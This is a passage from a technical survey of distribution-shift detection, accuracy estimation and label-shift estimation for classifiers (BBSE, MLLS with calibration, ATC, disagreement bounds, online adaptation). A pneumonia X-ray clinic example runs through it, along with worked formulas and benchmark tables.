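The predicted probabilities did best overall, even though most of these shifts violate the assumption behind the test, and anyone with a classifier already has them. With 1,000 images, this method detected 97% of the strong rotations and zooms, but only 40% of the shifts that removed part of a class and 10% of those that added faint noise. Pure label shift, the case that the theory covers, was among the hardest to detect, partly because removing a tenth of the zeros from a set of ten digits affects only about 1% of the images.

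Some detectable shifts do not reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite range. The tests detected the shift easily, but accuracy did not fall. They also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a supposedly random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), which does not affect classification either. A clinic that withdrew its classifier after every alarm would often do so unnecessarily.

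To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues propose a compromise that uses a few target labels. The clinic takes the X-rays that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target, has an expert label them, and checks its own classifier's predictions against those labels. In their experiments, this gave a good approximation of target accuracy with roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than images, or about 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 X-rays. This result is a little surprising because the procedure deliberately picks unrepresentative images, and it would be unwise to count on it elsewhere.

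### Accuracy when label shift holds

Under label shift the clinic can predict accuracy with no target labels. The classifier is right about the same share of each class as before, so only the mix of classes changes:

target accuracy = Σ q(y) p(ŷ = y | y), where the sum runs over all classes y

The example's classifier correctly classifies 80% of diseased patients and 90% of healthy ones. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 85% in the source and 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 90% = 88% in the target. The clinic gets the 20% disease rate from BBSE. Errors in that rate have little effect here because the classifier's accuracy is similar for both classes. If the clinic overestimates the disease rate by 10 percentage points, it underestimates accuracy by 1 point.

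*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that accuracy under label shift cannot fall below the accuracy on the worst class, because the worst possible target contains only that class. For the example's classifier this minimum is 80%, which the clinic knows before seeing any target patients.

Accuracy can also rise while the classifier becomes less useful to a doctor. The share of flagged patients who are diseased falls from 89% in the source (40 of every 45) to 67% in the target (16 of every 24). The LEAP method covers such cases by estimating the whole table of true and predicted classes in the target. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) explains that LEAP solves a system of linear equations that includes the label shift assumption, and that any measure of accuracy can then be computed from the table.

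If covariate shift holds instead, as in the second world of the earlier table, the same data imply an accuracy of about 82%, not 88%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. Even with complete knowledge of the labelled source distribution and of the target inputs, one can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for q(y|x), the probability of each class given an input.

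Suppose two versions of q(y|x) fit everything the clinic knows, and a classifier predicts, for each input, the class whose probability under the first version most exceeds its probability under the second. This classifier is more accurate if the first version is true, but the clinic cannot tell which one is. Predicting accuracy is therefore as hard in general as finding the best classifier for the target, which Ben-David and colleagues had already shown to be impossible without assumptions, so no single method can predict accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers that output sets of labels.

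### Average Thresholded Confidence

People who deploy classifiers often do not know which assumption holds, so many methods estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence instead. The simplest method averages the highest predicted probability for each example over the target data. This gives the right accuracy if the classifier is calibrated on the target, but Garg and colleagues note that networks calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on the target.

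Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) predicts a classifier's accuracy on the target using only a held-out labelled sample from the source and unlabelled inputs from the target. Suppose the classifier labels 850 of 1,000 held-out source X-rays correctly. The clinic ranks these X-rays from highest to lowest confidence and sets a threshold just below the 850th, say at 0.70, so that the share above the threshold equals the accuracy. It then counts the target X-rays above the same threshold. If 800 of 1,000 are above it, ATC predicts an accuracy of 80%. Confidence can be measured by the highest predicted probability or by the negative entropy, which is larger when the probability is concentrated on fewer classes.

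On the source data, some correct predictions fall below ATC's threshold, and an equal number of wrong ones lie above it. ATC is exact on the target only if these two groups are still equal in size there, which the clinic can't check without labels. In the example with three kinds of X-ray, the confidences are 0.97 for dense, 0.82 for clear and 0.60 for hazy ones. Average confidence predicts a target accuracy of 82%, which is right under covariate shift and 6 points too low under label shift. ATC predicts about 84% if the clinic breaks ties at random, which is wrong under both kinds of shift.

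Despite this, ATC did well in the 2022 experiments on image and text classifiers. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and true accuracy after calibration on source data. In the disagreement column, the predicted error is the rate at which two separately trained copies of the classifier disagree on the target.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC, negative entropy |
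|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Cell images from new experiments (RxRx1) | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The last three rows come from a benchmark with broad classes that each contain several subtypes. Every method became much worse when the target contained subtypes that were absent from training, as would happen if a dog class included new breeds. ATC still had the smallest error, but 18 points is too large for most decisions about whether to keep using a classifier.

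Garg and colleagues proved that ATC works, but only for a simple model with two features. One feature determines the class, and the other is only correlated with it. If the strength of that correlation changes between source and target, ATC still predicts accuracy correctly for any linear classifier that gives the first feature a weight with the correct sign. But if the first feature covers a narrower range within each class in the target, ATC can overestimate accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) still calls the method "heuristic yet effective" and proposes a variant with a separate threshold for each predicted class.

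### A bound from disagreement

A method that estimates accuracy well on average can still be badly wrong for a particular clinic. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that ATC and similar methods usually overestimate accuracy, and that the overestimate grows as the true accuracy falls. They therefore sought an upper bound on the target error instead of a best estimate.

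Their method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the clinic's classifier on the source and disagree with it on the target. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on the target minus the rate on the source. If the critic's labels were the true ones, disagreeing with the critic would be an error, and the discrepancy would be exactly the amount by which the error rate rises. The critic thus represents a pessimistic guess at the true labels. The method assumes that the guess is pessimistic enough, meaning that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the one that the true labels would give. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

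target error ≤ source error + discrepancy + √((n + 4m) log(1/δ) / (2nm))

where the clinic measures the first two terms on n held-out source patients and m target patients. Suppose the source error is 15%, and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 5% of source patients and 20% of target patients. The discrepancy is 15 points, so the limit is 30% before the allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 patients in each sample and δ = 0.01 the allowance is about 11 points, and the clinic can conclude that accuracy is at least about 59%.

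An unrestricted critic could disagree with the classifier everywhere on the target whenever the two sets of inputs do not overlap, which would make the limit useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use linear critics, which can only reweight the features or outputs that the network has already learned. They argue that the true labels are unlikely to be the worst possible ones, and that earlier experiments found simple functions of such features to be accurate even under large shifts. But they acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the limit itself. The theorem makes it easier to think about whether the error is below the limit, but the clinic still needs target labels to find out.

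One likely failure occurs with adaptation methods that train a network to make source and target features look alike. A critic given only those features can hardly agree with the classifier on source data and disagree with it on target data, so the discrepancy is small whatever the true error is.

Across 11 image datasets, excluding networks trained to make the two sets of features alike, the true error stayed within the limit for 99% of shifts when the critic used the classifier's outputs. The true error was no higher than predicted in only 30% of cases for ATC and 12% for average confidence. However, the limit was less accurate than ATC, differing from the true error by 15 points on average, compared with 7. For the excluded networks, the limit held in 75% of cases.

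Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic on a smooth substitute for the number of disagreements, because the count itself is not smooth and so is hard to optimise. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that even perfect optimisation of this substitute can fail to find the largest discrepancy, so the limit on the error may be too low. Their replacement found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the settings they tested. Disagreement is also used to monitor classifiers after deployment. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) aims to raise an alarm only when a shift reduces accuracy, and not in harmless cases like the leaning sixes.

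### Comparisons since 2025

Recent comparisons agree with the theory that each method suits some shifts and not others. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, tested ATC, LEAP and a method called DoC, which learns from artificially shifted samples how a change in average confidence relates to a change in accuracy. Under covariate shift, ATC and DoC were among the best methods and LEAP was no better than a naive baseline. Under label shift, LEAP was the best. Moreo also proves that a perfect method for calibrating on the target, estimating class proportions or predicting accuracy could be used to solve the other two problems. For instance, a classifier that calls every patient diseased has an accuracy equal to the disease rate, so predicting its accuracy also gives the class proportions.

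Confidence is also unreliable for estimating accuracy outside the standard image datasets. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that average confidence overestimates the performance of deployed radar detectors and that ATC can be substantially biased. It proposes comparing the detector's predictions with the class proportions of the training labels instead, and the resulting estimates were mostly off by less than 10 percentage points. This comparison is presumably misleading when the class proportions have changed.

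In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute errors in estimated accuracy to reliance on a single model, whose biases grow under shift and distort both its predictions and its confidence. They combine its predictions with those of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and measure how closely the original model agrees with the combination. They report consistent and substantial improvements over earlier methods. But a second model helps only where its mistakes differ from those of the original model.

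Real changes also rarely occur one at a time. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that most research on predicting performance makes strong assumptions about where the change originates, and considers cases in which the population changes and data quality deteriorates at the same time. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) address covariate shift combined with incomplete source labels. For example, a hospital may know for certain whether patients had pneumonia only if doctors sent them for further tests. Their estimator corrects for both problems, and in experiments with intensive-care records its estimates were closer to the true target error than those of methods that corrected for only one. It requires that doctors chose whom to test using only information in the records, and that the probability of disease given that information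 is the same in the source and target hospitals. Ulichney and Coston state that neither condition can be tested directly from the observable data.

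## Maximum likelihood estimation and the role of calibration

BBSE reduces each X-ray to a flag or no flag, so a dense X-ray, which almost certainly comes from a diseased patient, counts the same as a hazy one. Maximum likelihood label shift estimation (MLLS) instead uses the predicted probabilities to find the class proportions that would make the target X-rays most probable. It is usually more precise than BBSE if the probabilities are calibrated but can be badly wrong otherwise.

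### Reweight, average, repeat

If the clinic knew the new disease rate, the Bayes correction would give it the correct probability for each target patient, and if it knew those probabilities, it could average them to get the rate. It knows neither, so Saerens and colleagues alternate between the two steps. Their procedure is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when part of the data is missing, here the target labels.

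The procedure starts from the source proportions, q₀(y) = p(y). In round s, the expectation step corrects every patient's probabilities as if the current guess qₛ were true:

qₛ(y|xᵢ) = [qₛ(y)/p(y)] p(y|xᵢ) / Σ [qₛ(y′)/p(y′)] p(y′|xᵢ), where the sum runs over all classes y′

The maximisation step averages the results over the m target patients to get the next guess:

qₛ₊₁(y) = (1/m) Σ qₛ(y|xᵢ), where the sum runs over all target patients i

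The running example has only three different predictions, so the rounds are easy to do by hand. The table shows the disease probability for each kind of X-ray.

| Round | Current guess | Clear (760) | Hazy (88) | Dense (152) | New guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.182 | 0.600 | 0.971 | 33.9% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 0.102 | 0.434 | 0.946 | 26.0% |
| 3 | 26.0% | 0.072 | 0.345 | 0.923 | 22.6% |
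| Limit | 20% | 0.053 | 0.273 | 0.895 | 20% |

In round 1 the weights are both 1, so the new guess is the average of the uncorrected probabilities. In round 2 the weights are 0.339/0.5 = 0.677 for disease and 0.661/0.5 = 1.323 for health. A hazy X-ray gets 0.6 × 0.677 = 0.406 for disease and 0.4 × 1.323 = 0.529 for health, so its corrected probability of disease is 0.406/(0.406 + 0.529) = 0.434. The new average is 26.0%. After six rounds the guess is 20.2%.

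Each round increases the likelihood of the target data. Under label shift, the probability of an X-ray x in the target is Σ q(y) p(x|y). Bayes' rule replaces p(x|y) with p(y|x) p(x)/p(y), and p(x) does not depend on the proportions, so it drops out of the maximisation. What remains is

L(q) = Σ log Σ [q(y)/p(y)] p(y|xᵢ), where the outer sum runs over target patients and the inner one over classes

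This is why the clinic never has to model what X-rays look like. For a disease rate r, the example gives, apart from a constant,

760 log(0.2r + 0.9(1 − r)) + 88 log(0.12r + 0.08(1 − r)) + 152 log(0.68r + 0.02(1 − r))

At r = 0.2, the three brackets are 0.76, 0.088 and 0.152. These are the observed shares of clear, hazy and dense X-rays, so no other rate could fit better.

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that L is concave, since it is a sum of logarithms of linear functions. EM therefore cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum, and any standard convex optimiser would find the same maximum. The computing time per round depends on the number of patients and classes but not on image size. The estimates are always valid proportions, whereas BBSE's may not be.

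### Calibration with class-specific biases

MLLS treats the predicted probabilities as correct. Suppose a classifier produces only two scores, 0.99 for the patients it flags and 0.01 for everyone else. It still flags 80% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, so in the source data about 89% of flagged patients and 18% of the others are diseased. When 24% of target patients are flagged, MLLS estimates a disease rate of 23.5%, which is close to the raw flag rate because reweighting barely changes probabilities so near 0 or 1. BBSE doesn't use the scores, so it still gives 20%.

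The usual remedy for overconfident networks is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number T before turning them into probabilities. The clinic chooses T to fit held-out labelled source patients. Here the classifier is right 85% of the time, so temperature scaling moves the two scores to 0.85 and 0.15. The estimate becomes 12.9%, which is further from the truth than before. A single T can lower the classifier's confidence but cannot correct a tendency to predict one class too often or too rarely. After scaling, the average predicted probability of disease among source patients is 46.5%, although half of them have the disease.

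Alexandari and colleagues add a constant for each class, and call the result bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS):

p(y|x) = exp(z(y)/T + b(y)) / Σ exp(z(y′)/T + b(y′)), where z(y) is the raw score for class y and the sum runs over all classes y′

With T at about 2.6 and a bias of 0.29 towards disease, the two scores become 0.89 and 0.18, which match the observed frequencies, and MLLS returns 20%. For two classes, BCTS is the same as Platt scaling, a much older method. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier as well as its own bias.

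Alexandari and colleagues compared EM with BBSE and RLLS on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and a set of retinal photographs graded from 0 (healthy) to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. They resampled the test images to create shifts and measured the squared error in the weights. The table gives median errors, multiplied by 1,000, for their largest samples. RLLS here uses average predicted probabilities, not predicted classes.

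| Shift | EM, no calibration | RLLS, no calibration | EM, temperature scaling | EM, BCTS | RLLS, BCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, severe (α = 0.1) | 7.95 | 0.90 | 6.93 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| MNIST, one class raised to 90% | 3.16 | 2.98 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 3.38 |
| CIFAR-100, severe (α = 0.1) | 1,716 | 288 | 305 | 116 | 236 |
| CIFAR-100, mild (α = 10) | 363 | 101 | 139 | 88 | 73 |
| Retinas, healthy share 73% to 90% | 56.7 | 23.5 | 52.7 | 10.4 | 22.5 |
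| Retinas, healthy share 73% to 50% | 197 | 411 | 209 | 195 | 423 |

On CIFAR-10, EM had almost nine times the error of RLLS without calibration and about a quarter of it with BCTS. In terms of class proportions, EM's typical error fell from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.15. Temperature scaling alone barely helped there. RLLS gained little from calibration, as expected, since it measures the classifier's errors directly. However, RLLS did better than EM under the mild shift on CIFAR-100, and uncalibrated EM beat RLLS when the share of healthy retinas fell to 50%.

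The corrected probabilities also improved classification without retraining. With BCTS, accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points under the severe CIFAR-10 shift, by 0.8 under the mild one, and by about 4 on the retinal photographs. On CIFAR-100 it rose by 21 points even under the mild shift. Such a small change in class proportions can hardly explain a gain that large, so the correction probably also compensated for some other fault in those networks.

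MLLS also needs the source proportions p(y). Alexandari and colleagues recommend estimating them by averaging the predicted probabilities over held-out source patients rather than counting labels. With the scores of 0.99 and 0.01, that average is 45%, although half the patients are diseased. Suppose nothing changed after deployment. If the clinic set p(y) to the counted 50%, EM would settle at 45%, and the clinic would infer a shift that never happened. With p(y) set to 45%, EM would stay there and both weights would be 1. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with enough data, only the average prediction has this property, and they report that counting labels gave poor and sometimes harmful results when the calibration method had no class-specific bias terms.

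### Both methods match distributions

These experiments did not explain why calibration helps so much, or whether MLLS beats BBSE because it maximises a likelihood or because it uses finer predictions. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) answers both questions by treating the two methods as versions of one procedure.

Let z be any summary of an X-ray, such as the predicted class or the full list of predicted probabilities. Under label shift, z has the same distribution within each class in source and target, so

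q(z) = Σ p(z, y) w(y), where the sum runs over all classes y

An estimator computes weights to make the two sides match. BBSE uses the predicted class as z and solves the equations directly. MLLS uses the list of probabilities as z and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The solution is unique if the class distributions of z are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

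MLLS takes the relationship between z and y from the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of measuring p(z, y) on labelled data, so it depends on those probabilities being calibrated. Garg and colleagues prove that MLLS is consistent, meaning that its estimate converges to the true weights as the target sample grows, if the classifier is calibrated and the classes' distributions of predictions are linearly independent. For a calibrated classifier, the independence condition is equivalent to having an invertible confusion matrix of average probabilities. MLLS therefore requires calibration in addition to what BBSE requires, but it does not require an especially accurate classifier. For example, the two-score classifier with corrected scores of 0.89 and 0.18 does not distinguish hazy from dense X-rays, and MLLS still gets the right disease rate from it.

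Calibration in the strict sense used here means that, among all source patients who receive the same list of probabilities, each class occurs with exactly the predicted frequency. With three or more classes, checking the probabilities one class at a time is not enough. Garg and colleagues construct a three-class classifier that passes this check, yet when the true target proportions are 80%, 10% and 10%, MLLS gives 83.5%, 8.0% and 8.4%, even with unlimited data. BCTS does not guarantee strict calibration either, but Garg and colleagues use it as a practical substitute because it had worked well.

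They also derive the error exactly in a simple case. Two equally common classes follow bell curves centred on 1 and −1, and the classifier predicts the class on whose side of zero the input falls. It is right for a share s of each class and always reports confidence c. If the target proportion of the first class is α, MLLS misjudges that proportion by

|(1 − 2α)(s − c)/(1 − 2c)|

With curves of standard deviation 1, the classifier's accuracy s is 84%. If its stated confidence c is 95% and the true target proportion α is 20%, MLLS estimates 27%. BBSE converges to the correct 20% because the confusion matrix is still invertible. The MLLS error grows in proportion to both the miscalibration and the shift, so in this symmetric case miscalibration causes no error unless the class proportions change.

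### Two sources of error

For real samples, Garg and colleagues bound the error in the estimated weights by the sum of a finite-sample part and a calibration part. Up to constants, and under mild conditions on the predictions, the bound is

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ 1/(σ√m) + E/σ

where m is the number of target patients and E is the typical gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies in the source. The quantity σ plays the same role as in the bound for BBSE. (It is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ over the target, where f(x) is the list of probabilities.)

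Adding more target patients reduces only the first part. If the clinic recalibrates on n labelled source patients, E consists of a term that shrinks like 1/√n and the smallest error the calibration method can reach. For temperature scaling in the two-score example, that smallest error is not zero, so the estimate would stay at 12.9% no matter how much data the clinic collected.

Measuring a confusion matrix is a form of calibration. It amounts to replacing each score with the share of diseased patients among source patients who received the same prediction, which is 0.89 for flagged patients and 0.18 for the others. These new scores are calibrated however bad the original ones were, which is why BBSE works with any scores. But putting all flagged patients into one bin makes the estimate less precise. If the clinic knows the source distribution exactly and has 1,000 target patients, the standard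 error of the disease rate is 1.9 percentage points with the flags and 1.7 with the three separate scores. A clinic using the flags would need about 31% more target patients to be as precise. In this example, BBSE with average probabilities recovers nearly all of the lost precision.

Garg and colleagues ran MLLS with the probabilities implied by the confusion matrix to find out whether the objective or the binning mattered. They tested it on artificial data from two normal distributions and on resampled MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, drawing 100 datasets for each size of shift. This coarse version performed about as well as BBSE. Ordinary MLLS with BCTS beat the coarse version, BBSE and RLLS at every sample size and shift size, with a squared error 2 to 10 times lower. Its advantage was largest under severe shifts.

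On the artificial data they also sorted the true probabilities into varying numbers of equal-sized bins. With more bins, the error fell and σ rose, as the theory predicts. But a real clinic has to estimate the frequency in each bin from a limited number of labelled patients, and with too many bins those estimates become unreliable.

### Statistically efficient inference

MLLS gives a single estimate, whereas Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, construct estimators that come with confidence intervals and reach the theoretical minimum variance in large samples. These estimators work for numerical outcomes as well as classes, and can estimate averages and other quantities as well as class proportions.

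For an average outcome, their estimator has the form

average of b(x) over the target + average of w(y)(y − b(x)) over the labelled source

The function b predicts y from an input, and the second term corrects its errors. When nothing has shifted, all weights equal 1 and the estimator has the same form as prediction-powered inference, an existing method for combining machine predictions with a few labels. Lee and colleagues require b to have the right average within each class, so for a disease rate it must average 1 among diseased patients and 0 among healthy ones. The function (flag − 0.10)/0.70 meets this requirement, and averaging it over the target gives BBSE. Many other functions also meet it, and the efficient choice is the one with the lowest variance. With a very large source sample, the efficient function assigns −0.06 to a clear X-ray, 0.33 to a hazy one and 1.43 to a dense one.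 The standard error is then 1.7 points, the same as for MLLS.

Finding the best b requires the unknown weights, so Lee and colleagues start with an arbitrary guess, compute an estimate, and repeat the procedure with that estimate in place of the guess. They prove that the first estimate is already consistent, even if both the guess and the prediction model are wrong. This is an advantage over MLLS, which depends on calibrated predictions. The method reaches the minimum variance only if the prediction model converges to the truth fast enough.

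In simulations with 500 observations and a deliberately wrong starting guess, the new method's squared error for an average outcome was about 7% above that of an ideal method that knew the true weights. Earlier estimators by Lee and colleagues, which keep the initial guess, were 37% to 38% above it. The study also estimated the number of plankton in 329,832 underwater images from 2014, using 421,238 labelled images from 2013. The new method gave an estimate of 39,152 with a 95% interval 433 wide. Prediction-powered inference gave an interval 8,466 wide, but simply weighting the labelled images with confusion-matrix estimates gave one 578 wide, so most of the improvement does not require the new method. The study does not compare the intervals with the true 2014 count, and a narrow interval does not help if plankton images changed between the years. It also does not compare the new method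 with MLLS.

### The 2026 incremental update and what benchmarks can settle

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (April 2026) proposes LEIP, a method it claims beats EM with less calibration. LEIP first accepts the classifier's most confident predictions as correct and counts them by class. The share it accepts equals the classifier's accuracy on its worst class. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, corrects each prediction using the class proportions counted so far, and adds the most likely class to the count. Finally, it corrects all the predictions using the resulting proportions and counts them again.

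LEIP counts labels instead of averaging probabilities, so it only needs the most likely class to be right after each correction. This is a weaker requirement than full calibration, but counting can give a wrong estimate. In the running example, LEIP first counts the 152 dense X-rays as diseased and the 760 clear ones as healthy. Disease then looks so rare that LEIP counts all 88 hazy X-rays as healthy, and its final estimate is 15.2%. More patients would not change that estimate, whereas EM gets 20% from the same probabilities. LEIP assumes an accurate classifier that is confident about most cases, and the example's classifier does not meet that assumption.

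On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, where networks are accurate, LEIP did better than EM and RLLS in every test with BCTS or vector scaling. The results also show that such rankings are fragile. The table gives the average squared error in the weights, multiplied by 1,000, over 50 severe shifts (α = 0.1), with 2,500 labelled images for calibration on CIFAR-10 and 1,500 on MNIST. The last two columns give the EM and LEIP results when the source proportions in the weights come from label counts instead of average predictions.

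| Data and calibration | RLLS | EM, average | LEIP, average | EM, counts | LEIP, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 | 8.43 | 7.21 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 | 2.47 | 1.97 |
| CIFAR-10, BCTS | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 | 3.17 | 2.07 |
| MNIST, none | 2.62 | 2.99 | 3.14 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, temperature scaling | 2.61 | 3.50 | 3.74 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
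| MNIST, BCTS | 2.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

With average predictions, RLLS beats EM on both datasets until BCTS is applied. With label counts, EM beats RLLS on MNIST without calibration, and temperature scaling works better than BCTS on CIFAR-10. The results with counts contradict the advice of Alexandari and colleagues to avoid counts when the calibration has no class biases, and neither paper explains the difference. The two papers also sample differently, since Alexandari and colleagues could draw the same test image more than once. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* avoids this because it makes severe shifts less realistic.

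Some of the differences are also too small to matter. On MNIST with BCTS, the gap between LEIP and EM is less than a hundredth of a percentage point in a typical class proportion. A better estimate also does not always give a better classifier. In the LEIP experiments, correcting predictions with the estimated proportions under severe shifts raised accuracy slightly, but the average share of each class that the classifier recognised fell substantially because it missed more members of the rare classes.

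There is good evidence that MLLS with class-specific calibration is more precise than confusion-matrix methods under severe shifts. Two research groups found this on several datasets, and the theory explains it. The evidence for LEIP is much weaker, since it has been ahead on two easy image collections and has no proof of consistency. A clinic could learn more by resampling its own labelled patients to several known disease rates and comparing the methods. This would test precision and calibration but, like the other resampled benchmarks, could not show which method does best when pneumonia itself starts to look different. Maximum likelihood has its own robustness theorem for that case.

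## Class proportions that keep changing over time

BBSE and MLLS both pool the target patients and estimate one disease rate for all of them. Because pneumonia is seasonal, the average rate in the pool may differ from today's rate. The clinic could apply BBSE to its most recent patients only, but it would have to decide how far back to go. Including older patients makes the estimate less noisy but more out of date. The 2018 paper that introduced BBSE left this problem to future work.

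### Choosing a window

Suppose the clinic sees 100 patients a day and the disease rate has risen by 0.2 percentage points a day, from about 10% fifty days ago to 20% today. The patients in a ten-day window arrived 4.5 days ago on average, so the estimate lags by 0.9 points. The window contains 1,000 patients, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points. A 50-day window reduces the standard error to 0.8 points but increases the lag to 4.9 points. The table also includes a rise that is ten times slower and ends at 20%. Its last column combines the lag and the standard error into a root-mean-square error.

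| Daily rise | Window | Lag | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 10 days | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 points | 50 days | 4.9 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.02 points | 10 days | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.02 points | 50 days | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The short window is better for the fast rise and the long one for the slow rise, so the clinic cannot choose well without knowing how fast the rate is changing. With that knowledge, it would use about 12 days for the fast rise and 57 for the slow one. Even with those windows, a rise ten times slower would only halve the error, from 2.1 points to 1.0. *Operational Regimes in Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to wireless channels and gives the general rule that the tracking error grows with the cube root of the drift's speed, and that no method can improve on that rate.

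### Estimating the error rate without labels

*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) treats changing class proportions as an online learning problem, in which an algorithm makes a prediction at every step and may then adjust itself. Patients arrive one at a time, and the clinic never learns their true classes. The class proportions qₜ(y) can differ at every step t, while the distribution of features within each class stays fixed.

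Online learning algorithms normally need to see the loss after each prediction. Wu and colleagues show that the loss can instead be estimated from an unlabelled patient. Under label shift, the clinic already knows the classifier's error rate within each class, so it needs only the current class proportions, which BBSE can estimate from a single patient.

With the example's classifier, the estimated disease rate is (1 − 0.10)/0.70, or 129%, from a single flagged patient and −14% from an unflagged one. Neither is a possible rate, but the estimates are correct on average. When the classifier flags 24% of patients, their mean is 20%, the true rate. The corresponding estimates of the error rate are 22.9% and 8.6%, which average to the correct 12%.

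The clinic can also use the same flags to find the error rate of any other classifier it has measured on the source. For example, a stricter classifier that flags only dense X-rays misses 32% of diseased patients and flags 2% of healthy ones. It makes fewer errors than the original when the disease rate is below 40%, and more when the rate is higher.

Wu and colleagues judge a method by its regret, which is its average error minus that of the best fixed set of class weights chosen in hindsight. One of their methods, Follow The History, averages the single-patient estimates from all earlier steps and uses that average in the Bayes correction. Another, online gradient descent, adjusts the class weights slightly after each patient to lower the estimated error. The regret of both shrinks roughly like 1/√T over T steps. For Follow The History, this result requires predicted probabilities accurate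 enough that the true proportions are the best weights to use. For gradient descent, it requires the error to be a convex function of the weights, which was approximately true in their experiments.

They tested both methods, along with fixed windows, on streams of 100,000 CIFAR-10 images. The mix changed between 55% dogs and 55% cats, with every other class at 5%. The table gives the error rate (%) for a gradual change and for mixes that alternate with different periods.

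| Method | Gradual | Period 100 | Period 1,000 | Period 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Best fixed weights | 10.2 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Follow The History | 10.4 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Window of 100 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Window of 1,000 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Window of 10,000 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| Gradient descent | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.1 |

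A well-chosen window makes the fewest errors in every column except the one for a period of 100, where no method clearly improves on fixed weights. But a window as long as the period does worse than fixed weights, because just after each switch it contains only images from the opposite mix. On a natural stream of 58,437 computer science papers in order of submission, no window beat the plain average of the whole past. The window of 100 raised the error from 27.2% to 30.1%, while gradient descent lowered it to 25.5–25.7%. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend gradient descent as the default.

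### Dynamic regret

When class proportions keep changing, matching the best fixed classifier is a modest goal, because switching between classifiers can lower the error further. Suppose the disease rate is 20% for half the year and 50% for the other half. If the clinic must use one classifier all year, the stricter one has the lower average error, 12.5%. Switching classifiers when the rate changes would reduce this to 11.5%.

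Dynamic regret compares a method with the right answer at every step. Let Lₜ(q) be the expected loss at step t of the original classifier after correction with proportions q, and let q̂ₜ be the estimate in use. The dynamic regret is

Σ [Lₜ(q̂ₜ) − Lₜ(qₜ)], where the sum runs over all T steps

How small it can be depends on how much the proportions change. The usual measure is their total variation V, the sum of the absolute changes in every class's proportion from each step to the next. A rise in the disease rate from 20% to 50% adds 0.6 to V, whether it takes a day or a month, because the diseased and healthy shares each change by 0.3.

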